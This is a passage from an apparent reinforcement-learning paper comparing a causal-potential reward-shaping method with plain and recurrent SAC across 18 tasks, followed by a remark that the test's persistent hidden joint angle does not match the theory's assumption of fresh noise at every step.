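The causal potential beat unshaped SAC in 15 of the 18 tasks, though often by less than the variation between seeds. Its average score was 1.29 times that of SAC, but more than half of this gain came from a single Hopper task with widely varying results, so the median of 1.09 is more representative. Recurrent SAC had a higher average, 1.93, and a lower median, 0.89, because it did extremely well on a few tasks and failed on many others.

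The success of memory on some tasks also suggests that the test doesn't match the theory. In the theory, the hidden noise is fresh at every step, like the coin in the hallway, so remembering the past doesn't help predict it. In the test, a hidden joint angle carries over from step to step, so an agent can partly infer it from earlier observations.
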